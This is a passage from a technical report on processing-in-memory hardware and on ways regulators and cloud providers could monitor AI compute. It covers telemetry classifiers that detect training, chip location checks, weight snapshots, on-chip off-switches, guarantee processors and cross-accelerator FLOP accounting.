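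Ham and colleagues tested M²NDP on several workloads that normally run on a GPU, including token generation with Meta's OPT models, and found it 6.35 times as fast as a GPU on average. But that GPU had to fetch its data from a CXL expander over the 64 GB/s link. M²NDP's internal bandwidth is 409.6 GB/s, or 6.4 times as high, which accounts for almost the whole gain. M²NDP would compare much less favorably with a GPU that held all the weights in its own HBM. The weights of OPT-30B take up 60 GB at 2 bytes each, so one M²NDP device can generate at most about seven tokens per second for a single user. Eight devices together generated tokens 7.69 times as fast as one.

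In these tests, the GPU also took the host's place in launching the programs on the memory device, so a launch on computing memory doesn't have to come from the CPU.

### Hardware that moves work by itself

In all the designs above, a program has to request the memory-side work. Singh and colleagues designed NDS to speed up existing programs without changing them. A circuit in the host CPU monitors instructions as they run and detects regular loops, such as one that multiplies every element of an array by the same number. The first time such a loop runs, the circuit records it as a template. When the loop runs again, the hardware divides its iterations among 256 small processors, one per bank, and has the operating system move the data into the right banks. The CPU then pauses at the start of the loop until all the processors have signalled that they are done.

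The work moves to the memory without a request from the software, and the CPU is then idle while the memory computes. The host is still involved throughout, since it finds the loop, places the data and cannot continue until the memory has finished. NDS accepted only 15 of the 33 loops it detected in twelve test programs. Loops with branches inside them, irregular memory accesses or too little work stay on the CPU.

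In simulation, NDS ran the test programs 3.14 times as fast as one CPU core and 1.82 times as fast as eight, by geometric mean. A single bank-side processor took about 11 times as long as a host core, even after the hardware had improved its instruction order, so the gain comes from using many of them. On the attention step of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, NDS could use only 64 of its 256 processors and was slower than the eight CPU cores.

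### Calculating with the memory cells

A DRAM cell stores a bit as an electric charge. When the controller opens a row, each cell in the row shares its charge with a wire that runs along its column, and an amplifier at the end of the wire resolves the result to 0 or 1. If three rows open at once, three cells share their charge on each wire, and the amplifier outputs the majority value. If one of the rows contains only zeros, the result is the logical AND of the other two, and if it contains only ones, the result is OR. The carry in binary addition is also a majority of three bits, so a long sequence of these operations can perform ordinary arithmetic.

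The bits of a number usually lie in different rows of the same column, and each column works as a tiny computer. A row may have 65,536 columns, all calculating at once. But each column handles only one bit at a time, so the number of steps grows quickly with the precision of the numbers.

Some DRAM chips on the market can compute without modification. Tokuda, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *PuDGhost*, tested 96 of them. The memory controller sends three commands (open a row, close it, open another) with no more than 3 nanoseconds between them. This breaks the timing rules and causes the chip to open several rows together, up to 32. The team used a programmable test board to control the timing precisely. All 96 chips came from SK hynix because earlier work had found the effect only in that company's modules, though Tokuda and colleagues expect that chips from other makers could do it too.

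The results are not always correct. Data in neighbouring rows not used in the operation changed the outputs by up to 10%, and data in other columns by up to 48%. The team reduced the error of a matrix-vector product by a factor of 413 by avoiding unreliable columns and placing rows with fixed contents between the rows used for calculation. Opening many rows can also damage data elsewhere. *Memory-Centric Computing*, an overview of the field by Yüksel, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), reports that doing so can reduce the number of accesses needed to flip a bit in a nearby row by a factor of 158.

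Despite these problems, *MVDRAM* (Kubo, Qu and Cao, 2025) used four unmodified DDR4 modules for language-model inference. The models' weights had been compressed to a few bits each, which reduces the number of steps the bit-by-bit method needs. Single matrix-vector products ran up to 7.29 times as fast as on the processor. For whole models, throughput rose by a factor of 2.18 with 2-bit weights but only 1.31 with 4-bit weights. The processor and memory worked closely together throughout, and the cells cannot start a majority operation without commands from a controller.

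### Which designs need the host

| Design | What starts an operation | How the host knows it has ended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM-PIM and AiM | A memory command for every step | Each step takes a fixed time | Working chips |
| UPMEM | One launch for a whole program | It waits, then copies the results | Commercial product |
| M²NDP | One memory write for a whole program | It reads a status value | Simulation |
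| NDS | A circuit in the CPU that recognises a loop | The bank-side processors signal it | Simulation |
| Unmodified DRAM | Three commands for every majority operation | Each step takes a fixed time | Laboratory tests on real chips |

HBM-PIM, AiM and unmodified DRAM need a command from the attached processor for every operation. UPMEM and M²NDP need only a launch, much like a GPU kernel. NDS also needs a launch, but the CPU's hardware issues it rather than a program. None of these designs runs without a host, and no shipping product is known to. Gómez-Luna and colleagues reviewed five real systems, two from Samsung and one each from UPMEM, SK hynix and Alibaba. All five have a host CPU or GPU with access to the computing memory.

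Marvell's Structera A may be the product closest to an independent computer. It places Arm Neoverse V2 cores, which are general-purpose and can run long programs of their own, next to CXL memory. But it is still attached to a server, and every CXL device relies on the host for its management. *Mainframe-style channel controllers for modern disaggregated memory systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a recent exception in a field where very little research has become a product and almost nothing is widely used. The paper attributes the limited adoption to a lack of operating-system support for sharing such processors safely between programs.

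Research on that problem tends to give the host CPU more work. *GUTENBERG* (Lin, Gibbons and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that has 128 small processors in its memory stacks and runs several cloud services at once. The CPU admits every request, decides whether it runs in the memory or on the CPU, and checks that it accesses only its own service's data. The memory-side processors carry out each request independently after the CPU decides to send it there.

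### HBM4 and the new standards

Changes to the memory in AI accelerators are making room for more processing. Each HBM stack sits on a **base die**, a chip that connects the memory layers to the GPU. Manufacturers used to make this chip with the same methods as memory, which suit memory cells better than processors. For HBM4, Samsung makes the base die in a 4-nanometre logic process, the kind used for processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*. SK hynix uses a logic process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Samsung has supplied HBM4 in volume since February 2026, and SK hynix since the second quarter.

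Both companies still present arithmetic in the base die as a future product. In the first phase of its plan, Samsung wants to replace the large interface between the memory and the processor with a smaller one, which would free space on both chips. 민 reports that Samsung has also suggested moving the memory controller and some data-heavy operations into the base die. *NOVA* (2026), a design study, points out that logic next to the banks, inside the memory layers, takes up area and reduces the memory's capacity, while a base die can hold more units and still has fast vertical connections to the data.

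The memory controller may be the first component to move into the memory stack. Hardwareluxx's *Für NVHBM* reports that TSMC plans to put it in the base die of a custom version of HBM4E, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA reportedly wants TSMC to make the base dies for its own custom version, NVHBM. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) compared which of the controller's functions could move and concluded that memory maintenance should go first, because moving it doesn't reduce bandwidth.

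This matters even if the base die does no arithmetic for the user. In HBM-PIM, a controller on the processor issues the commands that trigger each multiplication. If that controller were in the base die, it could issue them inside the stack, and the GPU might send only a summary request. *TokenStack* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the base die contains the controller and a unit that coordinates attention, and moves data between memory layers without involving the host. No manufacturer has announced a product that works this way.

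Standards lag behind the hardware. In April 2026, the industry body JEDEC was close to completing a standard for processing in LPDDR6, a low-power memory that it wants to bring from phones into data centres (StorageNewsletter, 2026). A standard would let processor makers support computing memory from more than one supplier, which they have had little reason to do so far.

### Speed on language models

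The best measured results come from small models and single users, consistent with the arithmetic above. AiMX, a prototype card with many AiM chips, generates about 330 tokens per second with OPT-6.7B. At 2 bytes per weight, this requires reading about 4.4 TB/s. An A100 with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth could not exceed about 150 tokens per second on the same task, however good its software. The advantage would shrink with each user added to the batch, because the GPU can reuse the weights it reads for all of them.

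On the matrix-vector part of the work, a test system with HBM-PIM memory produced about 348 tokens per second with a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model, 1.6 times as many as an A100. The A100 would need little more than a quarter of its memory bandwidth to produce its roughly 220 tokens per second. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well the GPU was programmed, since launch overhead takes up a large share of the running time for small models.

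Samsung has also published results for CXL-PNM, a memory expander with built-in processing for language models. *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures*, a 2025 thesis, cites results in which eight of these devices had 31% higher throughput and 23% lower latency than eight A100 GPUs, with hardware that cost 30% less. The A100 dates from 2020. SK hynix claims up to 5.15 times the inference performance for its planned custom HBM, but this is the company's own best-case figure for a product it has not yet sold.

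## Monitoring through the host and its management software

Cloud companies already record who uses their machines and for how long, because they need to bill customers and find faults. Without any new hardware, server software can also collect data from the driver, the accelerator and the management controller. A government that wanted to start monitoring AI computing now would have to begin with these sources.

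### Billing and allocation records

According to Ansari, cloud providers routinely collect the type and configuration of the hardware each customer uses, the number of chip-hours, the layout of the GPU network, power draw and network bandwidth. They use this data for billing, fraud detection and improving their service. The provider's scheduling system creates an allocation record when it assigns chips to a customer. The customer has no access to that system, so the provider controls the whole read path.

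These records set an upper limit on the amount of computation, though they contain nothing about the customer's programs. A customer that rents 1,000 A100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At the A100's peak rate, that allows at most 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the EU threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about nine million chip-hours at peak speed, and more in practice because real programs run slower. The limit depends on the number format, since most accelerators run faster at lower precision, but not on how many kernels the host launched.

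Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim, two compute-governance researchers, to use chip-hours in this way. Providers would keep a running total for each customer and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning would show that a customer had rented enough chips for a large training run, but the customer might have used them to serve a finished model to the public.

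Providers also have to attribute usage totals to the right customer. Executive Order 14110 placed a duty on US cloud companies to check who their foreign customers are, similar to the duty banks have to check their clients. But each provider sees only the computing a customer does on its own service, and nobody currently adds up the totals across providers. A company's use of its own data centre doesn't appear in any provider's records.

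### Events in the driver and the hypervisor

The driver creates command queues, reserves memory and registers memory for network transfers. The operating system can log these steps, but on current NVIDIA and AMD systems it is not involved in individual launches. The log shows that a program prepared to use the GPU and how much memory it requested.

NVIDIA's driver also writes numbered error messages, called XIDs, to the operating system's log. The release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*, NVIDIA's service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, describe a function that groups related XIDs into bursts, identifies the type of fault (such as a memory error or a GPU that has lost its connection to the server), and indicates whether the fault disrupted a job. This helps technicians, but a training run without faults produces no error messages.

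The hypervisor assigns processor cores, memory and GPUs to virtual machines. Its log records when each virtual machine started and stopped and which GPUs it had. Providers often give a virtual machine direct access to whole GPUs. The GPU driver and NVML, the library that reads the GPU's telemetry, then run in the tenant's operating system.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant doesn't control the operating system. This is true when the provider runs the operating system and sells containers or finished AI services. But a tenant who rents a complete virtual machine or a physical server may control the software that reads the counters. The provider then has to rely on the hypervisor or the management controller, or ask the tenant to run a monitoring program.

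### Readings from the management controller

The management controller collects temperatures, power readings and fault reports from sensors on the server's boards and from the firmware of devices such as GPUs. It sends them without using the host's operating system, so even a tenant with full control of a virtual machine normally cannot change them.

NVIDIA supports both routes. Customers can install an agent (a small monitoring program) on the host. They can also use a separate "out-of-band" collector, which works outside the operating system and reads data such as the health status of GPU firmware components. The management controller usually provides fewer readings than the host's software and updates them less often. Its firmware is also controlled by the server's owner.

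| Source | Where the signal arises | Who controls the read path | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation records | The provider's scheduling and accounting systems | The provider | Who had which chips, and for how long |
| Driver events | The operating system that runs the GPU driver | Whoever administers that system, sometimes the tenant | Queues, memory requests and faults |
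| Hypervisor events | The hypervisor | The provider or owner | Which virtual machine had which GPU |
| Management-controller readings | Board sensors and device firmware | The provider or owner | Power, temperature and hardware health |
| NVML telemetry | The accelerator | Whoever administers the system with the GPU driver | How the GPU's activity changes over time |

### Recognising training in telemetry

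Of these sources, accelerator telemetry has the best evidence that it can separate training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used data, including power draw, network bandwidth and accelerator activity, from a university computing cluster called the MIT Supercloud. Ansari knew of no systematic test against users who try to avoid detection when he wrote in April 2026, but Rahman and Tajdari published one in June.

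Their monitor polls nine values through NVML once a second:

- the share of time in which the GPU is busy, and the share in which its memory is busy
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the compute units and of the memory
- the data sent and received over PCIe.

Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these values, and polling them doesn't measurably slow down the work. They describe only physical activity, so the monitor needs no access to model weights, training data or program code.

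NVML's utilization value is the share of time during which at least one kernel is running, regardless of how much arithmetic it does. A persistent kernel that is just waiting for the next request would therefore register as full utilization. The other values, power in particular, help distinguish waiting from computing.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The 867 training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, and 421 of them were attempts to disguise training. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 covered idle GPUs and other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

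The software divided each recording into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power, how much the power varied and how regularly a pattern repeated. A random forest then classified each window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The researchers kept all windows from a run together when they split the data, so they never tested the classifier on a run they had also used to train it.

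The features that describe change over time were necessary. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them had an arithmetic intensity (the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic) within the range of training. Prefill was almost identical to training by this measure, so a monitor that used only arithmetic intensity would confuse prefill with training.

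Training repeats the same step many times, which leaves a rhythm in power and memory use that the classifier can use. In the version intended for practical use, one random forest classifies work as machine learning or not, and a second classifies it as training or not. The second uses only the shape and rhythm of the signals, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so it depends less on the particular chip.

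### How reliable the classifier is

The classifier had an overall accuracy of 98.2%. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. On kinds of disguised training it had not seen before, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when the test included cases designed with access to the classifier. It scored 43% on the hardest kind.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% would cause many false alarms in a large data centre. If only 100 of 10,000 GPUs were training a model, then in any 30-second window the classifier would correctly flag about 99 GPUs and wrongly flag about 303, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. Watching for longer may not help much. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. This suggests that the errors come from certain workloads that are persistently hard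 to classify, rather than from random noise.

The alarm threshold is adjustable. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set a higher threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers. A provider could also combine the classifier with its allocation records and ignore customers who rent too few chips to matter.

The classifier worked well on new hardware if it was trained on a variety of GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was between 99.8% and 100%. Training on only one model gave weaker results. Accuracy remained above 90% when the training and test GPUs were both data-centre models, but classifiers trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from several data-centre models, but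 not necessarily from the exact model it wanted to monitor. Many workloads ran on several of the nine GPUs, so the test is better evidence of accuracy on new hardware than on new kinds of work.

Several things limit how far the figures apply to real data centres. The tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, while the largest training runs use thousands. All the chips were from NVIDIA. More importantly for false alarms, the workloads behind the 3.06% figure didn't include one of the most common, inference for many users at once, which is how commercial chatbots normally run.

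It is also unclear how the classifier would recognise training from communication between GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari believe it learned the characteristic NVLink traffic of large training runs, but none of the nine values measures NVLink, so it could have detected this traffic only through indirect effects, such as changes in power.

### Profiling every kernel

A profiler can collect much more detail than NVML. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues that checks what kind of inference a GPU is running. WAVE uses Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for analysing individual kernels, to read 24 performance counters for each kernel. It identified families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. This isn't directly comparable to the 98.2% for NVML, which was for a different task, telling training from everything else.

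According to Rahman and Tajdari, the profiling adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Nsight Compute is meant to help developers find out why a kernel is slow, and it may run the same kernel several times to collect all the counters. A provider could perhaps profile a short sample of a customer's work, but it could not leave the profiler on. NVML gives a much coarser picture with almost no overhead, and that seems to be enough in most cases to tell whether a GPU is training a model.

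### Who can change the readings

An operator that owns its hardware controls every read path in the table above. It keeps the allocation records, runs the hypervisor, administers the management controller and can replace the GPU driver. An outside verifier gains little from checking that these sources agree, because the operator could have altered them all to match.

Rahman and Tajdari propose protecting the read path in hardware. The monitor could read the counters from a protected area at the edge of the GPU's firmware, or through firmware that the chip checks at start-up. Each signed report would also need to include a fresh number so the operator could not submit an old recording. Their experiments assumed such protections and did not test them.

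Current counters offer much less protection. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions and link traffic, but that the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces intended for debugging. He considers them the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile operator, though suitable for domestic rules where providers cooperate. Today, NVML telemetry could therefore most realistically be used by a cloud provider that runs the operating system and monitors its own tenants, although a regulator would still have to rely entirely on what the provider reported.

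### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing makes monitoring harder for the provider. It lets customers process sensitive data on rented machines without trusting the provider's software. The CPU encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. A GPU in confidential mode blocks the host from reading its memory, and data travelling between the CPU and GPU is encrypted. The provider therefore can't inspect the customer's programs, model weights or training data, or the commands that the virtual machine sends to the GPU.

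"The host" includes both the customer's virtual machine, which loads the program and dispatches the work, and the provider's software underneath, which supplies that machine and keeps it running. Confidential computing hides the work from the provider's software, but the customer's driver still has access to everything it needs.

The driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, so the NVML readings stay on the customer's side of this barrier unless a program in the virtual machine sends them to the provider. On the H100, the standard confidential mode also turns off the performance counters that profilers use, because these could leak information about the work. A method like WAVE, which relies on these counters, would not work in this mode.

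The provider still knows who the customer is, how many GPUs it has rented and for how long. It can also measure the server's power use and the volume of network traffic. This information is enough to calculate the upper limit on FLOP described above, but it is less useful for determining whether the work was training.

Confidential computing can be compatible with telemetry monitoring. NVML values don't directly reveal the content of a customer's data, so the customer could agree to run a small monitoring program inside the protected virtual machine and still keep its data private. The provider could use attestation to check that the customer had not modified the program, which would give it more reason to trust the readings.

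### Where a chip is and what it runs

Much of the current political interest in monitoring AI chips is about their location. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have bought chips in countries where they were legal and sent them on to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to check where a chip is, in which a trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity.

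The response time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 5 milliseconds of sending its request, the chip is at most 500 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. It could be in Malaysia, but not in mainland China. A quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because network equipment can't make the signal travel faster than light in the fibre. A slow answer proves little about the chip's location, since the equipment can add delay.

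This kind of location check needs only an occasional signed answer from the chip. It works regardless of which component started the chip's work, or whether the chip was working at all, so it doesn't show what the chip was doing. Telemetry such as a power curve may show that a GPU is training a model, but not which country it is in.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*). Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's unnamed sources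 said that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn statements by companies and signals from the chip as acceptable ways to establish a chip's location under the bill. A sworn statement has the same weakness as a self-reported FLOP figure, although a company may face legal penalties for a false sworn statement. Infobae describes signals as the hardest method to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, found that they were also the cheapest.

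In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

NVIDIA already has software that could serve this purpose. In December 2025, it presented what became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The company also stated that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the software compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI processors. They are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau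 of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this figure shows how widely customers use the software, but not how well it would detect smuggling. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations.

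According to NVIDIA's technical description, an open-source agent on the host sends telemetry to an NVIDIA-run cloud service. The agent can read data but cannot change the machine's settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, it also obtains a signed record of the chip's firmware and configuration. An NVIDIA service compares this record with the expected values once a day or on request. This attestation can show that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has modified its firmware.

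NVIDIA does not describe a comparable signature from the chip for the power and utilisation readings. The agent collects them on the host, so an owner with full control of the host might be able to change them before they leave the machine. Customers can also request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature proves that NVIDIA issued the report, but the report could still contain a false reading that entered the system earlier.

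The telemetry in Fleet Intelligence includes power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. This is much of the data that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs, so it could in principle help to identify training. However, NVIDIA presents the software as a tool for maintenance, inventory and location audits, and has not announced a feature for identifying training.

Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without importing any hardware. New Commerce Department rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, address this. Eastland describes them as a first step toward keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models. To apply such rules, a provider has to know who its customers are and how many connected chips each of them uses, which it would find in its customer and allocation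 records.

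## Monitoring inside the processor and its package

Many proposals involve taking and signing readings inside the accelerator or right beside it, because an operator can alter readings that pass through its own software. The operator's software may still deliver a signed reading to the verifier, but changing the reading would invalidate the signature.

Writers on compute governance often call all such designs "on-chip", although the monitor can be in four quite different positions:

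| Position | What the monitor consists of | Who has to make the change | Can it work on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Extra circuits in the accelerator itself | The chip designer | No |
| Firmware | New code for small processors that the chip already contains | The chip designer, who has to sign it | Sometimes |
| Separate part | A chiplet (a small extra chip in the same package) or a component on the circuit board | The chip designer for a chiplet, possibly a third party for the board | Only on the board |
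| Enclosure | A sealed case around a chip, a server tray or a rack | Possibly a third party | In principle |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares these positions. Signals that stay within the die are the hardest to tamper with, but changing the die takes years. Changing firmware is faster, because NVIDIA reportedly already puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them can reach the whole chip, including its memory controllers. A chip with **secure boot** runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. An attacker with physical access may be able to bypass this protection by disturbing the chip's voltage during the signature check.

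An enclosure protects the device that measures computation, either by showing signs of tampering afterwards or by erasing keys and disabling the chip when sensors in its walls detect a break-in. It also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip and allow for repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. At that rate, technicians would often have a legitimate reason to open a sealed case.

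### The counters that GPUs already have

Ansari considers the H100's debugging counters, which also record memory accesses, the cheapest way to meter inside the chip because the circuits already exist. With some additional logic, a licence could also cap their values. But Monfared and colleagues point out that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress such counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log for storing their values.

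A counter in the arithmetic units counts operations regardless of which component launched them. A persistent kernel that runs for a week adds as much to the FLOP count as the same operations launched one by one.

Memory that performs computation is harder for these counters to monitor. When HBM-PIM multiplies the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix from the earlier example by a vector, the units beside the memory banks perform about 134 million FLOP. A FLOP counter on the GPU would presumably record none of them, since the GPU only sends the commands that trigger the multiplications. The GPU's memory counter could record more than 500,000 accesses, but these would look like ordinary reads of the weights. A long series of reads with hardly any arithmetic might be a sign of computation in memory, although a program that only copies data would produce much the same pattern.

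### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's 2023 design, which later proposals build on, records the model instead of the operations:

1. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its HBM. In a large training run, each chip holds only a part of the model.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
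3. An inspector picks a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the operator has to supply the transcript of the run it came from.
4. The two sides jointly check that retraining from this transcript would have produced those weights.

The operator gives the inspector hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the snapshots and transcripts, so the inspector doesn't have to see the model or the data.

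Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden run. If the run used 1,000 of an operator's 10,000 chips, and each of those 1,000 saved a snapshot during the run, an inspector who checks 44 chips at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. The operator could avoid detection by not declaring those chips, so Shavit also wants governments to track chips through the supply chain.

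The snapshots don't depend on how the work started. They would also capture much of what computing memory does. If processors inside the HBM carried out the optimiser update, the new weights would still be where the firmware copies from. The GPU's firmware would not capture weights that a program kept and updated in a separate memory expander. Retraining results might also become harder to compare, because arithmetic units in the memory may round numbers differently from those in the GPU.

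### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the accelerator's die. Each block independently checks whether the chip has up-to-date authorisation and stops essential operations if it doesn't. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to defeat all the others. But Ansari notes that the blocks are exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

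Ansari counts this design as metering because the blocks track an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A regulator who issued the allowances would know an upper limit on how much the chip had computed, much like the limit from chip-hours. The blocks do not record what the chip computed, and their main purpose is enforcement.

The allowance should run down at the same rate whether the host or the accelerator launches the work, because the blocks act on circuits rather than commands. Arithmetic inside the memory would use little or none of it, depending on what the blocks count. But HBM-PIM and AiM need a constant stream of commands from their attached processor, so a GPU without authorisation could no longer drive them. UPMEM's modules, however, get their programs from the host CPU, which has no such blocks.

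### Certificates for workloads

A **workload certificate** extends attestation from the chip's firmware to the programs and data. Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab does this with confidential computing. Keys stored in the CPU and GPU hardware sign a record of the software present at the start, along with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code and data loaded later for training. An auditor with detailed logs can check them against the signatures. To keep the model secret, software in the protected environment could do the checking and sign only a statement that the workload passed.

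A certificate covers only the work that the operator chose to run this way. The operator could certify a harmless job and run a forbidden one on other chips, or on the same chips at another time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) therefore treat checking declared work and searching for undeclared work as separate tasks. They think security features built into chips could give verifiers the most detailed view of how the chips are used. But rival states may not trust the chip's supplier, and verifying what a deliberately obscured program does is still an open research problem.

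The protected environments also have a poor security record. Monfared and colleagues list repeated attacks on Intel's and AMD's environments, and low-cost attacks that affect NVIDIA's. NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the protection it promises, but an operator has physical access to its own chips.

A certificate can cover a persistent kernel like any other program, because the operator loads the code once and the session key signs it. The signature doesn't show how long the kernel ran or how many requests it handled. With HBM-PIM, the memory commands come from the GPU's code, so an auditor could look for them in that code. Devices such as UPMEM's and M²NDP run their own programs, so the signed record would have to include those programs, and the memory device would need its own key to prove it had run them.

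### The guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or **flexHEG**, combine a small trusted computer with an enclosure that protects it and the accelerator. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sketched an early version with an "interlock" that the accelerator's instructions had to pass through. Petrie and Aarne call the trusted computer the guarantee processor. Inside the enclosure, it monitors the accelerator, checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result. The processor can be simple enough for its makers to publish the design, which rival governments could compare with randomly chosen chips. Any change to the rules could require signatures from several parties.

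In the most robust version, all data and instructions that enter or leave the accelerator pass through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. How hard this is to build depends on where the interlock is, since an H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its HBM, 900 GB/s with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne also want the interlock to encrypt what leaves the enclosure. They estimate that this would take about 0.5% of the H100's computing power for PCIe traffic, 3% for NVLink and 11% for the HBM. They recommend starting with the network card, which a third party could replace. An interlock there would handle traffic to other servers, but not between a GPU and its own memory.

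The guarantee processor could find out what the accelerator did with the data by requiring the developer's software to declare each operation, for example "multiply these two blocks of memory and store the result here". It would check the declaration by recomputing a random part of the result. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to keep up with a single compute unit, which is less than 1% of the accelerator chip.

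They roughly estimate that the log would record 10 kernels per second, at 1 KB each. That rate looks too low. An A100 that did nothing but the 3.5-millisecond matrix multiplication described earlier would run nearly 300 kernels per second. If it served Qwen3-8B with a separate kernel for each operation, it would run about 20,000 per second, and the log would grow by 20 MB per second instead of 10 KB. Many of the entries would be repetitive, so software could probably compress them.

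A persistent kernel causes the opposite problem, because a log of launches would have a single entry for the entire run. Petrie and Aarne allow the accelerator to make the declarations instead of the CPU, so the kernel could declare its operations as it runs them. Developers would have to build this into the kernel and would lose some of the speed that a persistent kernel provides. The guarantee processor could also only check results it can read. Petrie and Aarne warn that hidden state inside the accelerator would make this difficult, and a persistent kernel may keep more of its intermediate results there.

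Recomputing a result works the same way for memory-side processing, provided someone declares the operation. An interlock on the network card would not detect an undeclared multiplication inside the HBM, because neither the command nor the data would pass through the card.

### Counting FLOP across several accelerators

The accelerators in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the verifier has to add up their work without counting any of it twice. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock can keep a FLOP count for its own accelerator, based on performance counters, the kernels it runs or its power use. The rest of the method works like this:

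1. Each accelerator switches off and on again, which erases any data left from earlier work.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front of them. The log lists every session that may have contributed to the data, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

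The compute behind a piece of data is the sum of all counts in its log. For example, suppose two accelerators, A and B, pass their results back and forth:

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 5 units of work and sends the result to B | A: 5 | A: 5 |
| B does 3 units and sends the result back | A: 5, B: 3 | A: 5, B: 3 |
| A does 2 more units | A: 7, B: 3 | A: 5, B: 3 |

A's log now adds up to 10 and B's to 8. Both are correct. B's log leaves out A's last two units because they did not affect the data at B. If each interlock had kept only a running total, B would have returned 8 and A would have added it to its own 5, counting those 5 units twice. A's total after the last two units would then have been 15.

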